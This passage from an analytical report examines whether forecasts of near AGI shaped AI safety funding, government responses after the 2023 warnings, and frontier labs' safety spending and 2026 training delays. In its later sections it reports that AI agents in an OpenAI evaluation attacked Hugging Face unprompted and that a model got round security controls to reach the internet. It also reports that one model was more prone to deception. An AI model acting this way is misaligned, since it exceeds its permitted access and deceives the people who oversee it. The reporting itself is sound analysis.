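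Donors' concerns about their reputations may also have limited giving. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that works on AI safety, claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy could therefore only fund projects that were obviously safe for it. The podcast's makers call it one-sided. If Habryka is right, more public attention to AI may have made a major donor more cautious at a time when the warnings were expected to increase giving.

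### What Coefficient gave as its reasons in 2026

The clearest link between timelines and spending appeared in September 2026, when Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced that the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave shorter timelines as the first reason for the urgency, writing that many experts now thought transformative AI could come within a few years and that the writer's own timelines had shortened too.

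This is a documented effect of expecting AI sooner, and other people's forecasts may have contributed to it. However, the writer mostly credited their change of view to rapid progress in AI, systems that write software by themselves, the growth of AI companies' revenue and daily use of the technology, and did not mention public claims. The writer also thought most of the work was worth doing even if AGI was far off.

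Shorter timelines changed how Coefficient gave money as well as how much. It cut the number of people who had to approve a typical grant, and 12 days after the first conversation it agreed to give $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. It made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. In May 2026 its AI staff wrote, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that shorter timelines had led them to spend more time looking for people to fill gaps in the field. They had closed an open call for proposals because they didn't have enough staff to do both. By September Coefficient had the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI, on Manifund's estimate, but lack of staff was still the main limit, as it had been for Karnofsky in 2016 and Cotra in 2022.

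Coefficient's second reason was that it expected a wave of new donors and wanted to build up organisations that could use their gifts well. It was also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare, which AGI timelines don't obviously affect. Biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, slightly faster than AI grants.

Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If its AI commitments had grown at the same rate, they would have risen from $168 million to about $250 million. They reached $351 million, so about $100 million of the increase came from AI taking a larger share. Funders expecting AGI sooner could explain that shift, but so could better proposals or new staff. That expectation might also explain some of the overall growth, if donors gave more in total because they wanted to give more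 to AI.

Coefficient has used claims that AGI is near to persuade other donors to give. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, told donors that many experts expected AI to become smarter than people within a decade. Coefficient's funding from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes. The donors' reasons aren't on record, so only the timing links the increase to these claims.

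### Beliefs and wealth

Donors' ability to act on a forecast depends on their wealth, which often changes for reasons unrelated to AGI. The clearest example is the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, roughly two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave in an average year. FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August. AI safety lost one of its largest funders in the same year that Cotra brought her median forecast forward by a decade.

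Moskovitz's fortune was much less of a limit. *Biological Anchors* put the money behind Open Philanthropy at about $20 billion in 2022, and the later tally put his net worth at over $12 billion. Even the lower figure is about 260 times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. He could have afforded to give far more, which supports Cotra's account that money was not the main limit.

SFF's recent growth also came more from a new donor than from existing donors giving more. Its total rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder and provided $29 million. Tallinn provided $34 million, nearly the same amount the fund had recommended in grants the year before. He did offer another $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new grant scheme, on condition that others matched it.

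The largest new fortunes come from AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has announced an initial $25 billion for health and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. Manifund lists no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025 and estimates $250 million in 2026. As of November, the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants it was finalising in June, so the estimate could be far off.

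Anthropic's founders, staff and early investors may have even more to give. By one loose estimate, they have pledged or intend to donate $100 billion to $200 billion, assuming the company's value keeps rising. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, guesses that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. It thinks the field could soon receive that much every year.

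It is hard to separate how these donors' beliefs and wealth affect their giving. Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic are worth so much partly because investors expect AI to become far more capable. If a claim that AGI is near raises the price of those shares, it can increase giving to AI safety even if it makes nobody more worried about AI. If investors lose confidence, the donors could have less to give, perhaps without any change in their view of the danger. They also have a conflict of interest, because they profit from companies that some grantees want governments to restrict. Coefficient tries to avoid this problem with its own investments by giving its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity by default.

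### Grants compared with spending on AI

The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, chips and other capital. AI safety funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which is about 0.4% of that spending, assuming a round figure of $500 billion. In 2023, the $80 million from the three funders was about 0.3% of the $25.2 billion in private funding for generative AI. These percentages can't show whether safety funding kept up with the industry, because the first compares grants with capital spending and the second compares them with investments in companies.

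Even a consistent ratio would be only a rough guide. Data centres also run online shops and email, and safety researchers rent some of the same chips. The grant totals exclude what AI companies and governments spend on safety, and they include money for conferences, career changes and policy work. Research also costs less than construction. A team might need ten salaries and a modest computing budget to find a flaw in how companies train their models, however much those companies spend on buildings. How much money the field needs depends on how many good projects lack funding and on whether researchers can use more money well at short notice.

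## What did the public warnings of 2023 change in government?

Private giving to AI safety barely rose in 2023, but governments began responding to that year's warnings within weeks. The evidence is strongest in Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement when he announced an institute to test AI models. Britain had already committed £100 million to AI by then, so the warnings mainly changed how it used the money. European lawmakers said they acted mainly because of the spread of systems like ChatGPT, and President Joe Biden's order on AI doesn't mention the warnings.

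### The order of events

| Date | AI releases and warnings | Government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 14–15 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The British Budget mentions a planned AI taskforce |
| 22 March | FLI publishes the pause letter | |
| April | | Members of the European Parliament promise rules for foundation models; Britain gives its taskforce £100 million |
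| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | |
| 24 May | | Sunak meets the heads of three frontier labs |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | |
| 7 June | | Britain announces an AI safety summit |
| July | | AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 26–30 October | | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute; Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
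| 1–2 November | | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |
| December | | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, according to Murray of the University of California, Irvine. Politicians therefore had good reason to think about AI before that year's open letters were published.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated content, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter gave no date for AGI, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) assumed only that AGI was possible "and sooner than many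 expected". The FAQs also claimed that UNESCO was already using the letter to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics, though UNESCO's members had adopted the principles in question in 2021.

Hinton said more about timing. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He wanted researchers to slow down until they knew how to control the technology, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he also suggested global regulation. In another interview, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted that spring, he said general-purpose AI might be "20 years or less" away. That was much sooner than his old estimate, but it still wasn't a claim that AGI was near, meaning within ten years.

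The signers of the extinction statement asked for much less than those of the pause letter. They wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, but proposed no particular policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, and notes that no leaders of Meta had signed. Like the other two warnings, the statement gave no date for AGI, so all three count here as risk warnings.

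### Britain changes the purpose of its taskforce

The British taskforce is older than all three warnings. *AI Foundation Models Initial review*, by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, records that the Chancellor referred to the taskforce in the Spring Budget on 15 March. On 24 April ministers gave it an initial £100 million. In the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, they said they would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and on buying AI for public services. They hoped to raise productivity and give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. They also wanted it to set an example on AI safety, but most of the announcement was about growth.

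The extinction statement could not have led to the £100 million, because the funding was announced first. The pause letter had been public for about a month by then, but whether or not it influenced the plan, growth remained the main aim.

By 18 June the aim had changed, and the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research as a key focus for the following months. In the eight weeks between the two announcements, Hinton left Google, Sunak met the leaders of the frontier labs, and those leaders signed the extinction statement.

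At the meeting on 24 May, Sunak and his visitors discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The Center for AI Safety published its statement six days later, so its publication can't have started Sunak's interest in extreme risks.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based partly on two people with knowledge of it. Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to a summit he was planning for the autumn, and persuaded them to let his officials test new models before release. But only a small circle should have seen the declaration by then. Sunak may have had an early copy, or the two people may have confused this meeting with later conversations. If they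 were right about the invitation, Britain was already planning its summit before the declaration came out.

Britain announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers to the warning that experts had issued "last week". As with António Guterres's proposals at the UN that month, this shows that the warning affected how Britain justified the summit, but not that it affected the decision to hold one. The announcement also mentions G7 talks in May. Members of the European Parliament had called for a global summit in April, though they wanted Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene it.

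Sunak (2023) gave the clearest account of his reasons on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He quoted the extinction statement and said that when AI's biggest developers issue such warnings, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then said he was acting that day, and the first measure he described was the AI Safety Institute. His other reasons were that only the companies were testing their own models, and he didn't want them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security.

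The institute grew out of the taskforce, so the warnings helped turn a programme mostly about using AI into one that tested it for dangers.

The warnings didn't persuade Sunak to regulate. He told his audience that loss of control was not something to lose sleep over "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. A warning without a date made it easier for him to decline, because he could accept it and still treat the danger as distant.

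Other politicians and officials explained Sunak's choices differently. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the pause letter. Tudorache was defending a rival approach and had no inside knowledge of the British cabinet, so his remark shows only that the timing is consistent with the letter having influenced Sunak. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak concentrated on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in bodies such as the G7. Critics suspected he wanted to attract AI companies, or that talk of superintelligence would distract from harms AI was already causing. Sunak could have had several of these motives. The warnings gave him a subject on which Britain could lead without competing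 with the EU over regulation or with the United States over the size of its industry.

### What came out of Bletchley

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak wanted other nations to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, as the Bletchley Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and has 28 signatories, including the United States and China, according to Timelines Wiki. The declaration put no binding duties on companies. According to Quartz, the summit also produced a deal to vet companies' models before release and an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel.

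The panel has a documented link to the extinction statement. Six weeks before Sunak proposed it, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a similar global panel in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. ANSA (2023) reports that she cited the warning by "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts." The panel's first full report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025. Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and had helped FLI write the letter.

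The testing deal was harder to put into practice. British officials asked the labs for their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run a copy of the model. TIME reports that the companies refused and that officials privately admitted it had been a mistake to ask. The two sides settled on testing through the companies' own computers, without the companies keeping logs of the tests. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them frontier models that the public couldn't use yet. It often kept secret both its results and whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the tests had improved safety.

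### The United States acts without citing the letters

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It followed the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in July. The order required companies to tell the government when they used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also required the Commerce Department to work on watermarking.

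FLI had asked for several of these things in March, including tracking of powerful systems and large computing clusters. This is only weak evidence of influence, because other groups were proposing such measures too and the order doesn't mention the pause letter or the extinction statement. The order's drafters did share the signers' worry about AI escaping human control, and they wanted to cover models that might do so through deception. But they listed this risk alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the order opens with more familiar problems such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. ITPro Today likewise contrasts the White House's concern about "tangible problems" with Sunak's warnings about losing control.

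Britain's example may have influenced the American decision to set up an AI Safety Institute more directly than the letters did. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at Bletchley, and GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* describes some surprise that she did so right after Britain had announced its own. If she was following Sunak, the extinction statement influenced her indirectly, but the Commerce Department also needed somewhere to do the testing that Biden had just ordered. The American institute had about a tenth of the British one's budget.

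In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that its pause letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. It listed later developments, including hearings in Congress, emergency White House meetings and a stricter draft of the EU's AI law, but offered no evidence that the letter caused any of them. In the same press release, Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and said that no new laws had passed.

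US legislators introduced many more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022. In Congress, the number rose from 88 to 181, according to Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. Most of those laws dealt with particular uses, such as policing, profiling or fake videos in political advertising. The signers of the pause letter had mentioned propaganda, but they worried most about loss of control, which these laws did little to address.

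### The survey of local officials

Hatz and colleagues also measured opinion among elected officials of American counties, cities and townships. They put the same questions to 524 officials in spring 2022 and to 504 in May and June 2023.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
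| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% | −15 |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is unlikely to be due to chance. If opinion had stayed the same, two random samples of about 500 people would rarely differ by more than six points.

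The survey can't show how much of the rise came from the warnings. By the second wave, officials had heard about ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton, all within about six months, and the extinction statement appeared while the survey was under way. Every official lived through the same events, so there was no comparison group that had seen the chatbots but missed the warnings. Hatz and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other influences and note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation.

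An extra survey wave in February 2023 would have helped, because ChatGPT was already famous and FLI hadn't yet published its letter. Researchers could also compare officials who answered just before 30 May with those who answered just after, but this would test only the extinction statement's effect over a few days. Even if researchers knew whether the warnings changed officials' opinions, they would learn little about policy, because 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

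### Europe adds rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. A model like GPT-4 is hard to fit into such a law because people can use it for almost anything. The EU's member governments had noticed this before the 2023 warnings, and their joint negotiating position of 6 December 2022 included rules for general-purpose AI. They adopted it six days after ChatGPT came out, too soon to have written those rules in response.

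The European Parliament gave the subject serious attention the following spring. In an open letter in April, members working on the Act promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). The Next Web quotes them as saying that the arrival of powerful AI, public access to it and its rapid improvement had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". According to Fox News, the 12 members also rejected the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message that AI needed significant political attention.

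This is good evidence about both causes because the people drafting the law wrote it at the time. They gave the technology as their reason for rethinking the Act and treated the pause letter as support for a conclusion they shared. The letter may still have affected the timing. Without it, the members might not have written their own open letter that month or called for a summit.

The final law puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The makers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In an explanatory passage, the drafters listed problems of control and alignment with human intentions among the risks, and credited "international approaches" with identifying them. They probably meant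 Bletchley and the G7. If so, the extinction statement may have had a small, indirect influence on the Act's wording.

### What lasted

No government imposed the moratorium FLI had asked for, and the leading labs did not jointly pause. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Executive orders need no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

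Both institutes survived changes of government, but under new names. In February 2025 Britain's new Labour government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had given it a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, so the change left it closer to the dangers that concerned the 2023 signers. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of arranging voluntary tests with companies, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Peters and Hogwood found that American agencies tend to outlast the public concern that led to their creation, and both institutes fit that pattern so far.

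The EU's rules have lasted best because only new legislation can change them. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the British nor the American institute has comparable powers.

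## Do AI companies spend more on safety when they say AGI is near?

The EU can fine a frontier lab that neglects serious risks, but the labs' safety spending still depends largely on what they promise and whether they deliver it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety because superintelligence might arrive within the decade, but it apparently never delivered most of it. The labs gave up more in 2026, when they delayed training and held back models. They mainly cited what their models could already do and how some of those models had misbehaved, while forecasts of AGI played a smaller part.

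### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". Existing training methods relied on people judging a model's answers, which they couldn't do reliably for a system much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, had four years to solve the main technical problems.

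They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They would train it on tasks that people couldn't check unaided, using other AI systems to help with the checking. They would search the trained system's behaviour and internal workings for problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them.

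OpenAI promised to devote to the problem, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed, so it would shrink as a share of the company's computing power as the total grew. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, which left it unclear how much was for Superalignment itself. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to a source familiar with the team, nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 5% a year, but if its total computing power doubled annually, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% after three years.

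Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller allocation from the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. When Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account.

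The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired chief executive Sam Altman and staff forced his return. Sutskever had been the team's most powerful advocate, and he never came back to work. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from its first days. If so, OpenAI may never have planned to give the team the amount it had advertised.

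The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 experiment on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as people would have to supervise superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 performed better than the weaker model, though not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power had blocked more ambitious work.

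Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into its planned four years. It reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff, and Goldman (2024) cites a report that their work would become part of wider research efforts. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would focus much more on testing models in development than on theoretical work for future ones.

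OpenAI set up the team because superintelligence might arrive by 2030, according to the company's own explanation, but that possibility had much less effect on the team's budget. The announcement also advertised jobs, so the promise of funding could attract researchers immediately while OpenAI put off most of the spending.

### DeepMind plans for AGI by 2030

Google DeepMind chose its research methods based on an early date for AGI. In April 2025, Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan, Shane Legg and colleagues at the company published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which they said they were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that very capable AI would arrive by 2030. Legg had already given even odds of AGI by 2028.

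They therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, one that a company could adopt quickly if AGI came early. They favoured methods that fit the way companies already train models. In one, AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems. In another, a company monitors a model in use and limits what it can access, in case training has failed to align it. Researchers might design a different kind of AI that was easier to make safe, but if that took 15 years, it would come too late for AGI in 2030.

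This argument needs only a reasonable chance that AGI will arrive early, much like Holden Karnofsky's 2016 case for AI safety at Open Philanthropy. It is an example of a short timeline affecting which safety work a lab prefers. But the paper was a research plan and did not commit DeepMind to a particular budget.

### Anthropic ties safeguards to capabilities

Anthropic tried to write a policy that would work whenever AGI arrived. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out what the company must do once a model has certain dangerous abilities. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Such a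 rule requires little of the company while dangerous abilities are far off, so people who disagree about timelines can support it.

The policy did change what Anthropic built. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes developing classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated them and other protections in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and Anthropic takes some credit for that. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that now have one.

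On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that required less of the company in future. Karnofsky, who had since moved to Anthropic, led the rewrite. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, compared the two versions.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause training and release | No implied pause |
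| Protecting model weights from hackers working for governments | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Anthropic had to argue that risks were acceptable once a model could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must pursue its own published goals once AI could fit two years of past progress into one |
| Public reporting | Documents on individual models | Also an assessment of overall risk every three to six months |

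Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and gave several reasons for loosening the rest. Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't say the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available before such trials finished. Governments had also done less than it hoped, and no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

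The company also feared that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. The old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy left the safeguards for its most capable future models largely undefined. The company expected to work them out later and hoped that governments would help, but AI then advanced faster than the tests or the laws. A company can write safety rules without forecasting AGI, but it still needs enough time to prepare between one level of capability and the next.

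Expecting AGI soon may not reliably make companies promise more on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund were less worried about losing the commitment to pause. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, but thought it could at least have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for safety.

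### Delays and a shelved release in 2026

OpenAI slowed development of an upcoming model, Astra, in August 2026 under its own version of such a policy, the Preparedness Framework. After early tests, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached a "Critical" level of skill in cyberattacks. A model at that level could invent and carry out attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and slowed Astra's development until the required safeguards were ready. OpenAI was responding to a test result, which is much how Anthropic had intended its own original policy to work.

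OpenAI was also dealing with a security breach. AI agents in one of its evaluations had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger security, more monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research, citing both the breach and Astra's test results. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

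The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is substantial, but it isn't comparable with the 20% promised to Superalignment in 2023, which was meant for research into future models rather than for monitoring models at work.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one got round security controls and gained internet access. Then on 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance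 against unauthorised behaviour. It was also more prone to deception than earlier models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

Persistence is useful to customers, so OpenAI was holding back a model that might have sold well. The sacrifice was fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Jackson credits the company for its decision but objects to a private company making it.

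Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would spend the time on alignment and on protecting the new model's weights, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads.

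Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross the company's own threshold. A few weeks later, it also adopted a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to improve its successors.

Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. He had explained his general reasons in September, when several lab leaders called for slower development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

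Amodei's warning included a date, but he based it on what models were already doing. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from that year's weaker models about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His warning and his company's delay had the same cause, so the delay might have happened without the essay.

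The public statement could still have added some pressure. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called Anthropic's measures first steps towards voluntarily following the laws he was proposing. He wanted companies to assess risks, submit to testing and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He also wanted legal limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and on training or deploying more capable models without better safeguards. Anthropic would have looked inconsistent if it had asked Congress for these limits while starting its next training run on schedule.

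### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing them as dangerously good, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that CEO Dario Amodei's policy proposals that month would lead critics to accuse him of wanting strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Marc Andreessen had made a similar accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, in 2023.

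The June proposal only partly supports the charge of regulatory capture. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal covered models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a company just above the limit could still face a heavier burden relative to its revenue than Anthropic. If compliance cost $25 million a year, for instance, that would be 5% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.05% for one earning $50 billion.

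Amodei's November proposals fit the charge less well. A company looking for protection would probably want one national law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. But Lotz reports that Amodei wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. If Congress adopted his proposals, the government could block Anthropic's own models.

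The timing of the delay doesn't settle whether it was marketing, because a company with honest safety concerns can still choose a convenient day to announce them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days later, too late to raise the sale price, though by then the company could better afford to wait. OpenAI shelved its model the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking responsible was especially useful.

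Better evidence would come from what the companies gave up. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. But researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and a better training run in January might recover some of the lost time. If Anthropic lost customers to a competitor and still extended the delay, that would be hard to explain as advertising. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is occasionally forced to act by circumstances.

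One such circumstance is a shortage of chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that while Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing a training run frees chips for paying customers. Records showing that most of those chips went to alignment and security work would support OpenAI's stated reasons, while records showing that they went to ChatGPT would suggest that the pause also solved a business problem.

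Staffing would be another useful measure if it counted hiring as well as transfers. Moving more than 100 people to safety work is a large change if Anthropic leaves their old jobs empty, but a much smaller one if it soon replaces them. The senior capabilities leads would be harder to replace, so their move is stronger evidence than the total number. It would also help to know how many of the people who moved were still working on safety a year later, since OpenAI quickly lost its Superalignment researchers.

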